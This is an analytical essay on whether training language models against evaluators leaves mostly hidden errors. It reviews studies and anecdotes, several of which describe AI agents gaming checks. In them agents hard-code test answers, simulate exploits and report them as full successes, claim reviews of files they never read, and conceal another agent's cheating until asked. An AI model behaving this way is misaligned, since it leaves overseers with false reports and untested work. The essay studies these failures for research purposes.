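# Does training AI against evaluators make its errors surface later? The objections and the evidence

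## What the claim says, and three ways to read it

In machine learning, an evaluator is whatever judges a model's output, either during training or when someone decides whether to accept finished work. It can be a person, a suite of automatic tests or another AI model. Evaluator optimization means training or selecting a model so that its outputs score well with an evaluator. Almost every commercial language model goes through some form of it after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text.

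Training against an evaluator can steer a model away only from the mistakes the evaluator notices, and no evaluator notices all of them. Some researchers think that training therefore removes the visible mistakes and leaves, or even encourages, the hidden ones, so that a well-trained model's errors tend to surface late. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the claim means, and it can be read in at least three ways.

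### How a model learns from verdicts

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop now common for mathematics and code. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the evaluator scores each one, in the simplest case with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The training software subtracts the average score for that problem from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes that kind of attempt more or less likely.

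If the evaluator accepts two of four attempts, the mean score and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each accepted attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each rejected one gets −1. If the evaluator accepts all four, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Because the advantages depend only on the evaluator's decisions, an accepted attempt with an error the evaluator missed gets the same +1 as a correct one, and the model becomes slightly more likely to produce something like it again.

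The scores can come from human raters, who read competing responses and pick the better one. Leading companies still pay for this. The system card for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, a technical report released with the model, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers. But people are too expensive to consult at every training step, as *Lecture 9* of RLHF Book's online course on reinforcement learning from human feedback notes. Developers therefore train a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to predict which response people would prefer, and use its predictions as scores. Scores can also come from a test suite, which runs the output, usually a program, and checks whether it behaves as it should. *RubricHub* (2026) groups unit tests with maths problems that have a known solution, and notes that this approach needs tasks with a clear right answer.

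Developers increasingly use AI judges for work that can't be checked mechanically. The judge is a language model that decides which of the yes-or-no criteria in a rubric the output meets. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied such judges on 24 investment-banking tasks, each with between 67 and 128 criteria. The paper observes that the same grade can serve as a benchmark score and as a training reward, so a blind spot in the judge can distort both the model and the measurement of the model.

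All of these evaluators make mistakes. Egashira and colleagues note that unit tests rarely cover everything a program might do, and AI judges often accept wrong answers. A judge's accuracy can also overstate how well it detects failures. In the banking data, the outputs met 66.3% of the criteria, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right about two-thirds of the time without catching a single failure.

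### Caught and escaped errors

An error is caught if the evaluator rejects it when judging the output, and escapes if the evaluator accepts it. An escaped error can be discovered only later, if ever. The escape rate is the share of all errors that escape. Detection latency is the time between when an error is made and when it is discovered.

Software testers have similar measures. The American Software Testing Qualifications Board's *Glossary of Software Testing Terms v3* defines an "escaped defect" as one that a round of testing should have found but missed. It also defines a defect detection percentage, which is the number of defects found by one round of testing divided by that number plus any found afterwards by other means. Subtracting this percentage from 100% gives only an estimate of the escape rate, because the calculation leaves out defects that nobody ever finds.

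Machine-learning researchers count outputs more often than individual errors. Their false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that an evaluator accepts. (Testers would call each such acceptance a false negative, because the test missed a defect.) Youden's index, or J, measures how well the evaluator distinguishes correct outputs from wrong ones. It is the share of correct outputs that the evaluator accepts minus the false-positive rate.

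An evaluator's error rate alone does not show whether a model can exploit the errors. Egashira and colleagues distinguish random evaluator errors, which do not depend on the output's content, from systematic ones, which do. A judge that occasionally flips its verdict at random makes random errors, while one that accepts any answer containing a certain keyword makes systematic errors. A model can learn to supply the keyword, so the false-positive rate can climb during training even though the evaluator has not changed.

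The evaluator used in training cannot reveal the errors it misses, so researchers hold back a second check. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trained models against one judge and used a stronger panel of three judges only for evaluation. The held-out gap is the score on checks the model could see minus the score on checks it could not. A wide gap suggests that the model has learned to satisfy the visible checks without doing the job equally well.

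### The claim

The claim is that evaluator optimization penalizes the errors the evaluator catches, which makes them rarer, but not the errors it accepts. Where an accepted error makes an output look better than an honest attempt would, training rewards it. The errors that survive are therefore disproportionately ones the evaluator cannot detect, and people find them later, when they use the output, build on it or watch it fail.

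Experiments on this go back at least to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which uses the term "U-Sophistry" for misleading persuasiveness that training on human feedback produces unintentionally. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes something similar from a user's perspective. Work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced, often seemed to go well, but the model later turned out to have achieved much less than it had appeared to. The essay attributes this mostly to how training grades tasks that are hard to check. It relies largely on one researcher's experience with unusually difficult work, so it provides little evidence about how common the problem is in ordinary use.

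The fullest statement of the claim comes from Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, they discuss AI systems that do alignment research, which studies how to make AI behave as its developers intend. They grant that discovering errors late is tolerable in most fields, because later experiments and real-world use expose earlier mistakes. But they worry that in alignment research, a flawed safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the flaw.

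### One example, three readings

Bowkis and colleagues make several distinct points about errors, and each can be true while the others are false. An example with invented numbers helps distinguish them. A model attempts 1,000 tasks and makes at most one error per task. Before training, it makes 100 errors. The evaluator catches 70 of them after one day, and the other 30 escape and surface after 200 days. After training, the model makes only 20 errors on the same 1,000 tasks, of which 5 surface after one day and 15 after 200 days. Because the model is now better, its owners also give it four times as much work.

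| | Before training | After training | After training, four times the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Errors | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Errors that surface after 1 day | 70 | 5 | 20 |
| Errors that surface after 200 days | 30 | 15 | 60 |
| Late share of errors | 30% | 75% | 75% |
| Mean detection latency | about 61 days | about 150 days | about 150 days |
| Late errors per 1,000 tasks | 30 | 15 | 15 |

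The composition claim is that, after training, escaped errors are a larger share of the errors that remain. This is true in the example, where the share rises from 30% to 75%. Mean latency also rises, from (70 × 1 + 30 × 200) / 100, or about 61 days, to (5 × 1 + 15 × 200) / 20, or about 150 days. Both increases require only that training remove a larger fraction of the caught errors than of the escaped ones, here 93% against 50%. Bowkis and colleagues mean this when they write that errors will be "concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch".

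The evaluator in the example has not changed. The defect detection percentage falls from 70% to 25% because the model has mostly stopped making the kind of mistake the tests are good at finding. A manager who tracked that percentage might well conclude, wrongly, that the tests had deteriorated.

A stronger reading, the rate claim, is that escaped errors become more frequent per task than before. This is false in the example, where late errors fall from 30 per 1,000 tasks to 15, so someone who delegates a single task runs half the risk of a late error. But the rate claim can be true even when training makes a model much more accurate. If training had left 5 early errors and 40 late ones, total errors would still have fallen by more than half, while late errors would have risen from 30 to 40.

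Bowkis and colleagues come close to the rate claim when they suggest that AI-generated alignment research, even after human review, could contain more errors than equivalent human research. But they compare AI work with human work, while the example compares a model with an earlier version of itself. A model could improve on its earlier version and still do worse than a careful person, so evidence for one comparison does not support the other.

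The total claim is that the number of escaped errors in the world rises, if only because people delegate far more work. The untrained model produced 30 late errors on 1,000 tasks. The trained model has a lower rate of late errors per task, but it produces 60 because it is given 4,000 tasks. Any workload more than twice the original would have raised the total. Bowkis and colleagues also make this point, and add that a large volume of AI-generated research may push human reviewers to hurry, which would raise the escape rate. This is the easiest of the three readings to satisfy and the least informative about training. Whether 60 late errors are acceptable depends on the value of the 3,000 extra tasks.

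### Why a longer average delay proves little

A rise in the average delay before errors are detected does not by itself show that oversight is getting worse. In the example, multiplying each error by the number of days it goes unnoticed gives 6,070 error-days for the first 1,000 tasks and 3,005 for 1,000 tasks after training. Exposure to hidden mistakes roughly halves, even though the average delay more than doubles. If the AI then does four times as much work, exposure rises to 12,020 error-days, about double the original figure, but that increase comes from the extra volume, and the average delay does not change further.

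Real records can mislead in the same way. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, traced 125,183 bugs in Linux, the operating-system core that runs Android phones and many servers, from the change that introduced each bug to the change that fixed it. The mean delay was 2.1 years and the median 0.7. The mean was higher, at 2.8 years, for bugs that developers fixed in 2025, partly because they had found some very old ones, which raised the average even though it reduced the backlog.

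Fewer errors and longer delays can also occur together. *Who Writes the Bugs?* (Qu, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, reports that weekend changes to the kernel introduced bugs less often than weekday changes (8.25% against 8.94%), but those bugs lasted longer, at 2.87 years on average against 1.97. Qu suspects that careful, experienced contributors work at weekends while fewer reviewers are around. None of this involves training against an evaluator, so it is not evidence for the claim, but it shows that the pattern in the example can arise in practice.

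A short average can mislead just as badly. Someone who checked the trained model 100 days after it finished its 1,000 tasks would find only the five errors discovered within a day, and might report a mean latency of one day and an escape rate of zero, because the 15 late errors would not have surfaced yet. Qu gives the same warning about recent kernel bugs, since a bug from 2022 cannot yet have a ten-year lifetime.

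### Four objections

The three readings matter because an objection can refute one but not another. Proof that training halves the late errors per task would refute the rate claim but not the composition claim. Critics raise four main objections.

One objection is that more capable models make fewer errors of every kind, including those evaluators miss. Even Redwood Research's critical essay gave about a 70% chance that the behavior it describes would be greatly reduced within a year, though it expected similar problems to persist on the tasks that are hardest to check. Another is that the errors evaluators catch and the errors they miss often have the same causes, so training against the caught errors also removes the missed ones. A third is that evaluators also improve, and may find more errors sooner. The last is that training on feedback raises accuracy on net, even when the feedback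 is flawed. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) states this position in its title.

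## The case for the claim

Defenders of the claim start from the training loop described earlier. They don't need to assume that models plot against anyone or that evaluators are unusually bad.

### The selection argument

Redwood Research's April 2026 essay also appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum, where a curator summarized its reasoning roughly as follows.

1. An output's reward depends only on what the evaluator can observe, so a wrong output that looks right earns as much as a right one.
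2. On hard-to-check tasks, looking right is often cheaper than being right.
3. Training therefore produces models that aim at looking right. On easy-to-check tasks this still means doing good work, because little else passes. On hard-to-check tasks it may not.

The curator traces the argument to Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like*, so the argument predates the models people now use to illustrate it.

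The argument depends mostly on the second step, where "cheaper" needs a more exact meaning. A reward of 1 is the same whether the model took few steps or many to get it. Unless training also penalizes length, it favors a shortcut only if the evaluator accepts the shortcut more often than it accepts honest attempts.

Suppose the model's honest attempts at a task are correct with probability *p*. The evaluator accepts correct outputs with probability *t* and ordinary wrong outputs with probability *f*. An honest attempt then passes with probability *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*, which equals *f* + *pJ*, where *J* = *t* − *f* is Youden's index. If the evaluator accepts a polished fake with probability *g*, training pushes the model toward the fake whenever *g* > *f* + *pJ*.

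Suppose, for illustration, that *t* is 0.9, *f* is 0.3 and *g* is 0.6, so *J* is 0.6. On a task the model gets right one time in five, honest attempts pass 42% of the time and fakes pass 60% of the time, so training favors faking. On a task it gets right nine times in ten, honest attempts pass 84% of the time, so training with the same evaluator favors honest work. If fakes pass only as often as ordinary mistakes, *g* equals *f*, and honest attempts pass more often than fakes whenever *p* and *J* are above zero. The argument therefore depends on systematic evaluator errors and is strongest for tasks near the limit of what the model can do.

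### Passive filtering and active selection

Two processes could leave a trained model with mostly hidden errors. In passive filtering, training removes the errors the evaluator can see and gives convincing errors no special advantage. In active selection, training rewards errors because they are convincing.

Passive filtering is enough to support the composition claim. In the earlier example, the model made 100 errors on 1,000 tasks before training, of which the evaluator caught 70 and missed 30. Suppose training corrects 65 of the caught errors and none of the missed ones. The 30 missed errors, which surface late, are now 86% of the remaining 35, but a user is no more likely to encounter one than before.

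Filtering isn't always this harmless, because training also rewards errors the evaluator accepts. Suppose training increases all accepted outputs, correct or not, by the same proportion until the caught errors are gone. In the example, escaped errors rise only from 30 to about 32. But on a harder task, 20% of attempts might be correct, 20% wrong in ways the evaluator misses, and 60% wrong in ways it catches. The same process would then raise both accuracy and the rate of escaped errors from 20% to 50%, a result that both critics and defenders of the claim could cite.

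Active selection goes further by making convincing errors more common even relative to correct work. One researcher who commented on the Redwood Research essay had built a small training game, Word Chain, in which the model must link words that appear together in common phrases. Models learned to trick the reward model by insisting that their phrases were very common when they weren't, and usually left the trick out of their written reasoning. The researcher designed the game to produce this behavior, so the result shows that active selection can happen but not how often it does. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports a similar effect with human raters.

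### What Greenblatt saw

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay, had been giving Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 difficult projects, often with agents working for long periods without supervision. In his most detailed example, he asked Opus 4.5 to make some Python code run asynchronously, so that it could do several things at once, and to let users interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program calling the old ones. It didn't add the interruption points or test anything. The existing tests passed because the code they covered had not changed. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. Greenblatt found the problem when he spot-checked the result. When he asked whether the model had actually done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

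In a similar case, a model ran a script to set up new machines, the script printed errors, and the model reported that the job was done. Greenblatt found that it wasn't when he tried to use the machines. On large projects, the models tended to skip the parts that were harder and where it was less obvious whether the work was done, then present long lists of what they had finished.

Some of it was plain cheating. When a model builds a software exploit, it can reasonably simulate one stage while it works on another, but Greenblatt found models presenting mostly simulated exploits as full successes. He saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on certain kinds of task with a tempting shortcut, though he doesn't know how widely that rate applies. In another project, several agents worked in parallel to improve a score and one of them cheated. The model that merged their work knew this but didn't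 tell him until he asked. It then told him immediately, but he had already wasted time tuning the merged version.

He concludes from such experiences that AI outputs are coming to seem good faster than they are becoming good, especially where checking is hard. He didn't measure either trend. He also changed the kind of work he was doing at about the time Opus 4.6 came out, which he says makes even the two models hard to compare.

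Greenblatt uses the selection argument to explain particular habits. If a grader notices a visible failure but not a missing part, silently skipping the part is safer than attempting it. If failing tests have usually meant low reward, a model does better by writing narrow tests it expects to pass than by running the whole program. A penalty for length, or training software that cuts off long attempts, would reward stopping early. Greenblatt calls the overall tendency "apparent-success-seeking". He thinks it is mostly a patchwork of learned habits and motivated reasoning, and he doubts that it involves deliberate sabotage.

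He infers these claims about training from the behavior of finished models, and he labels them as guesses. In many of his examples, he can't tell whether a bad incentive or a lack of ability caused the behavior. He also doesn't know how much of the behavior would remain if developers graded all their current training tasks perfectly.

### How write-ups mislead AI reviewers

Greenblatt routinely has a second AI check the work and finds that this gives a reasonable picture in straightforward cases. It works less well when the agent that did the work also commissions the review, because that agent sometimes writes instructions that encourage a gentler review. Reviewers often miss cheating unless someone tells them to look for it and specifies the kind. Some write-ups convinced reviewers even when the reviewers' instructions described the exact type of cheating that had occurred.

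Greenblatt also found that reviewers' ratings could track real progress surprisingly poorly, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. Even without training, someone who runs ten agents and keeps the result the reviewer likes best is optimizing against an evaluator, and may pick one that cheated. Greenblatt did sometimes get better work by choosing among competing attempts this way. He also noticed that when a system used periodic reviews to decide what to work on next, reviewers seemed to get worse at judging the project's quality, even when their review process differed somewhat from the one the system used.

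He resolved about 80% of one problem and about 50% of another with prompts and checks he tailored to each. He thinks a general-purpose fix, without his judgment about what to look for, would have done worse.

### The concessions and the forecast

Greenblatt concedes that his projects are unusually autonomous and difficult, and he expects these problems to be much rarer when a programmer works closely with a model on ordinary software. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells less. He had not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie, and they usually answered honestly when asked plainly whether they had finished. Opus 4.6 also left far fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5, although he attributes most of that to its ability to handle more text at once.

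Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behavior would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely eliminated by then. Both forecasts are for tasks that are as hard for the new model as his were for the old one, with similar autonomy, and that are similarly difficult to verify. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. He thought similar behavior would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree, automated checks don't help, and verifying an answer may be little easier than producing one.

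Some later measurements favor the optimistic part of the forecast. According to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 gives a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. The security startup Gray Swan tested models for reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the task. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both 4.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. So the best models now rarely cheat on that test, but not every developer has made this improvement.

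These rates vary a lot between tests, however. On a different benchmark, peralice (2026) found in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10%, with almost no cheating in most environments. In one environment built to tempt models, adding a line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7% but barely affected Fable 5.1's. A low cheating rate on a test that a model can recognize is therefore weaker evidence about how it behaves in ordinary work.

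Peralice nearly missed an error during the same investigation. An automatic grader had flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions, but peralice skimmed them, found the model's account persuasive and suspected that the grader was broken. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's description differed slightly from those in its code, and that the difference mattered. The investigation took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

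Greenblatt was less sure of progress on overselling, and it was still common in the autumn of 2026. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of files and compared their final reports with records of what they had opened. The underlying paper, Tosato's *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), reports that agents left files unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap, so about 55% of all runs were misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read everything. Much of that difference presumably comes from the unread files themselves, but the false report removes the user's reason to check them.

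Results from ordinary use look much better. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organization Transluce, reports severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one, the agent removed a failing test it had been asked to convert, then said it had converted the tests. The 2% covers only severe cases, while Tosato's figure also includes simple omissions, so the two don't conflict. Together they fit Greenblatt's expectation that the problem depends heavily on the kind of work.

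### What commenters said in reply

The most substantial reply to the Redwood Research essay came from an AI company employee whom other commenters call Sam. He accepted the essay's observations, which persuaded him that the behavior was more common than he had thought. But he argued that the models follow simple learned rules and do not strategically pursue hidden goals, which makes their failures easier to detect and measure. Greenblatt agreed with much of this, and admitted that he had wrongly expected companies to train away obvious cheating before releasing a model. Sam's argument does little to weaken the selection argument, which never required models to act strategically, but it suggests that a determined check would catch many of these errors.

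Wei Dai, another commenter, raised the possibility that an AI might try hard, make an innocent mistake on a difficult problem, and produce an answer that looks right both to people and to itself. Such an error would surface just as late, and changing the reward for honesty would not remove it. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* similarly suggests that research tasks, which models still struggle with, may look "unverifiable" today as much because of current models' limits as because of the tasks themselves. If so, some of what Greenblatt attributes to grading is due to models' lack of skill.

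A third commenter observed that much of what is hard to check is only hard to check now. After six months, for example, developers could compare a strategy memo's predictions with what happened and train on the result. This would catch some errors that would otherwise escape, though the commenter conceded that it wouldn't help much with conceptual questions that experts still dispute years later. Greenblatt worries that models rewarded for long-run results might instead learn to tamper with the evidence over longer periods. He presents this as a risk from more capable systems, and none of his examples show it.

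### What the argument supports, and what it assumes

The selection argument strongly supports the composition claim, because passive filtering is enough to make it true. The rate claim requires either active selection or hard tasks on which accepted errors increase along with correct answers. The total claim depends mainly on how much work people delegate. Greenblatt's cases illustrate the mechanism but can't establish the rate claim, because he had no version of the same model from before this training to compare. Most of them also surfaced while he was still working on the project, so they aren't evidence of errors that stay hidden for months or years.

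Active selection keeps working only if the evaluator's blind spots last long enough for training to exploit them. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect this in some fields, describing "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A flaw that most experts share won't disappear when a company hires more of them. Skipped work is a less stable blind spot because someone can identify it and write a rule against it. One commenter on the Redwood Research essay had heard from a supplier of training tasks that Anthropic had done this, and saw less partial work in Opus 4.7, released a few days after the essay.

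The model must also be able to find the blind spot, since training can reinforce only what the model produces. This doesn't take much insight, because a model that sometimes leaves out the hardest step, for whatever reason, will learn to do it more often if the omission goes unpunished. Subtler tricks may take more ability, which is one reason to expect them from stronger models.

Finally, errors in the blind spot have to be an easier way to pass the evaluator than correct work, and this can change as the model improves. With the invented numbers above, fakes pass 60% of the time, so training favors them only while fewer than half of the model's honest attempts are correct. If the model goes from 20% to 60% correct, training against the same evaluator starts to favor honest work. But if the model's fakes have also improved and now pass 70% of the time, training still favors them, because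 honest attempts pass 66% of the time.

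## More capable models may make fewer errors of every kind

Critics of the claim point out that as a model gets better at a task, its honest work passes the evaluator more often. A model that can do the task has little to gain from faking it, and it also makes fewer innocent mistakes. Critics therefore expect each new generation to leave fewer errors, both those evaluators catch and those they miss.

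The objection has some force, because a large enough gain in accuracy lowers the rate of escaped errors, whatever happens to the mix of errors. The rate of escaped errors per task is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that the evaluator misses. Suppose an older model gets 40% of tasks wrong and the evaluator misses 30% of those errors, so errors escape on 12% of tasks. A newer model that gets 15% wrong will have fewer escaped errors unless the evaluator misses at least 80% of its errors. If the newer model gets less than 12% wrong, it will have fewer escaped errors even if the evaluator misses all of them.

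The guarantee holds only if both models do the same tasks. Comparing model generations also can't isolate the effect of training against evaluators, because newer models usually differ in size and pretraining as well as in how much evaluator optimization they have had. Such comparisons can still show whether escaped errors are becoming rarer in practice.

### Passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones

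*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures escaped errors fairly directly with 30 programming tasks. Each task gives a coding agent a written specification and a suite of visible tests, which the agent can run any number of times. The visible tests check one feature at a time. After the agent finishes, the researchers run a hidden suite that combines the features. For a database, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test might need all three in a single query. The hidden tests add no requirements to the specification, and each task has a reference program that passes both suites.

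A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones has a held-out gap of 28 points. When the visible score is close to 100%, the gap nearly equals the share of hidden tests the program fails, so it is a reasonable measure of how much the visible tests missed.

All the models came close to a perfect visible score. Their hidden scores varied widely, and stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores, although none had a gap of zero. This is good evidence for the objection, because the better models left fewer escaped errors on the same tasks. It is also a very clear example of the composition claim, because the programs had so few visible failures that nearly all their remaining errors were ones the visible tests could not detect. This was true of the strongest models as well as the weakest.

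The kinds of failure also fit the objection. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had written each feature separately, without the shared code the features needed to work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code that grouped rows could not find columns that the joining code had produced. That looks more like poor design than cheating, and stronger models did it less.

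How much to trust the trend depends partly on how "stronger" is measured. The paper ranks models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and calls this a "coarse proxy". MMLU doesn't test whether a model can write a program, let alone a large one. General scores can also rank models wrongly for a particular kind of work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, but lost by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version.

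The comparison also included only a handful of models, from different companies and running in different agent software, so those differences could explain some of the apparent effect of capability. The direction of the effect is probably right, because when Zhao and colleagues sorted the models by a programming benchmark, the stronger group again produced more genuine solutions. But the data are too limited to predict whether or when the gap would reach zero.

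### Longer programs and longer searches

The gap grows with code size. In the paper's detailed analysis, the 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeds, rises by 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, and the average rises too. The abstract gives the increase as 28 points. The reference programs range from about 1,500 lines to about 110,000, a 73-fold difference, so the fitted line rises by about 50 points from the smallest to the largest. Individual tasks fall far from that line, and code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (*R*² = 0.21). Still, the largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

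So capability and task length pull in opposite directions, and developers tend to give better models longer tasks.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents would close the gap themselves if they had more time. They ran the agents in a loop that repeatedly asked for a better version of the program, and tried three ways of choosing which version to build on. The typical gap never disappeared, and the worst gaps often widened as the search went on.

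In the clearest example, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Early in one run, it produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version only looked up answers in a 2,900-line table, which the agent had filled by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Because the search selected versions by visible score alone, it kept the lookup table and dropped the real compiler.

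An earlier study by the same group, which the paper includes as an appendix, found a similar pattern when agents tried to speed up code for graphics chips. The agents improved the public measure more often than they improved realistic performance, and the gap grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. The models' underlying ability didn't change during these runs. The extra steps only gave the agents more chances to optimize against the same evaluator. New generations of models often combine greater ability with heavier optimization, and these experiments suggest that the two can have opposite effects on the gap.

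Adding visible tests that combined features narrowed the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed it on several others. The researchers suggest that richer tests help when a model has the skill and lacks only the signal. If so, some of the remaining gap comes from a lack of ability and should shrink as models improve.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. Its developer had checked it against a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs, and it passed them all. On the benchmark, the compiler scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for unsupervised agents on this task was 55 points.

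Almost all of the remaining errors came from the compiler accepting invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. It handled valid programs well, and the test suite its developer had used contained only valid programs. Counting a function's arguments is easier than much of what a compiler does, so the model probably left the check out because no test required it, not because it lacked the skill. Better models should close the part of the gap that comes from hard design problems, but they may not close the part that comes from requirements nobody tests.

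### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Hidden tests share some of the limits of visible ones. In March 2026 METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, published a study that used human reviewers instead. Four open-source maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes) written by AI. The pull requests were attempts to fix 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades fixes with automated tests, and about nine in ten had passed those tests.

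The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. To find out how strict they were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers' acceptance averaged 24.2 points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. That result is solid and held in all three projects. Acceptance also improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5 and a 95% range of about −1 to 20. When METR kept only models that had been state of the art on release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For one project, scikit-learn, it reversed. Without the adjustment for the human baseline,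 the difference was larger and clearer, at 15.5 points with a standard error of 4.6. METR regards the slower improvement as only weak evidence.

The weak result bears more directly on the objection than the solid one. A change that passes the tests but has a fault a maintainer would reject is an escaped error. If test scores rise faster than acceptance, the share of tasks that end in an escaped error grows with each model generation, even though the tasks stay the same. That would be the increase described by the rate claim, and the opposite of what the objection predicts.

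But maintainers reject code for many reasons, including bad style, and the reasons changed over time. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, many more changes passed the tests, but maintainers also flagged more that passed without properly fixing the issue. With Claude Opus 4, mostly what changed was that fewer changes failed the tests and more had code quality as their only problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved the quality. So the more serious errors that tests missed may have become more common for a while before milder ones became predominant. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers five models and 95 issues.

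The study probably understates what the models could do. They got one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

A critic on LessWrong disputes that acceptance rose at all. The critic compared three descriptions of the merge rates: a gentle upward slope, a single step up in late 2024, and a flat line. The critic left out one data point at a time, fitted each description to the rest, and measured how badly it predicted the missing point. The flat line had the lowest error score, 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the slope. The critic concluded that language models had not become better programmers for over a year.

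Five models are too few to support that conclusion. With so few points, a flat line can outperform a sloped one simply because a slope fitted to four of them is unreliable. Others replied that the sample mixed flagship models with cheaper ones, which could hide a trend, and that it stopped before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers thought were a clear improvement. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old. Even a flat line would not support the objection, because if test scores rose while acceptance did not, the extra passes were all changes that maintainers would have rejected.

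### Errors can become subtler before they disappear

A pass-or-fail verdict can stay the same while the work improves. Another researcher on LessWrong showed this by giving 12 OpenAI models, released over about three years, three attempts each at the same task. The task was to reproduce an experiment in which two programs debate what digit an image shows, with one having to argue for a wrong answer. They take turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural network that sees six pixels in total. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and counted how many each attempt met.

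The number of requirements met rose from GPT-3.5 onward, and by GPT-5.6 all three attempts were correct. The usual pass-or-fail score would have hidden the early progress, because almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed and the ability then seemed to arrive all at once. This result supports the objection, but it covers a single task, from a paper published in 2018 that the models may have seen in training.

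The failures along the way are less comforting because they became harder to notice. GPT-3's code was plainly broken. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders where the hardest parts should have been, which a reader would notice quickly. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote programs that looked mostly right but had mistakes such as a missing minus sign on the liar's turns. A program with that mistake still runs and produces results, but it tests the wrong thing because the two debaters cooperate when they are supposed to compete.

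As models improve at a task, their errors may become subtle before they disappear, so the number of errors that reviewers miss could rise and then fall. In an invented example, an early model makes 90 errors in 100 attempts, and a reviewer misses 5 of them. A better model makes 60 errors, of which the reviewer misses 30, and an even better one makes 10, of which the reviewer misses 6. Total errors fall at each step, but missed errors rise from 5 to 30 before falling to 6. METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern. If this pattern is common, the objection is right about tasks that models have nearly mastered but wrong about tasks they have just begun to manage.

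### Results on real work

Many tasks are still in that middle stage. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested six leading models on 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, short research reports and the planning of experiments. Each model got about the same context as a new employee and one attempt per task, with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. They add that these may have been the easier criteria.

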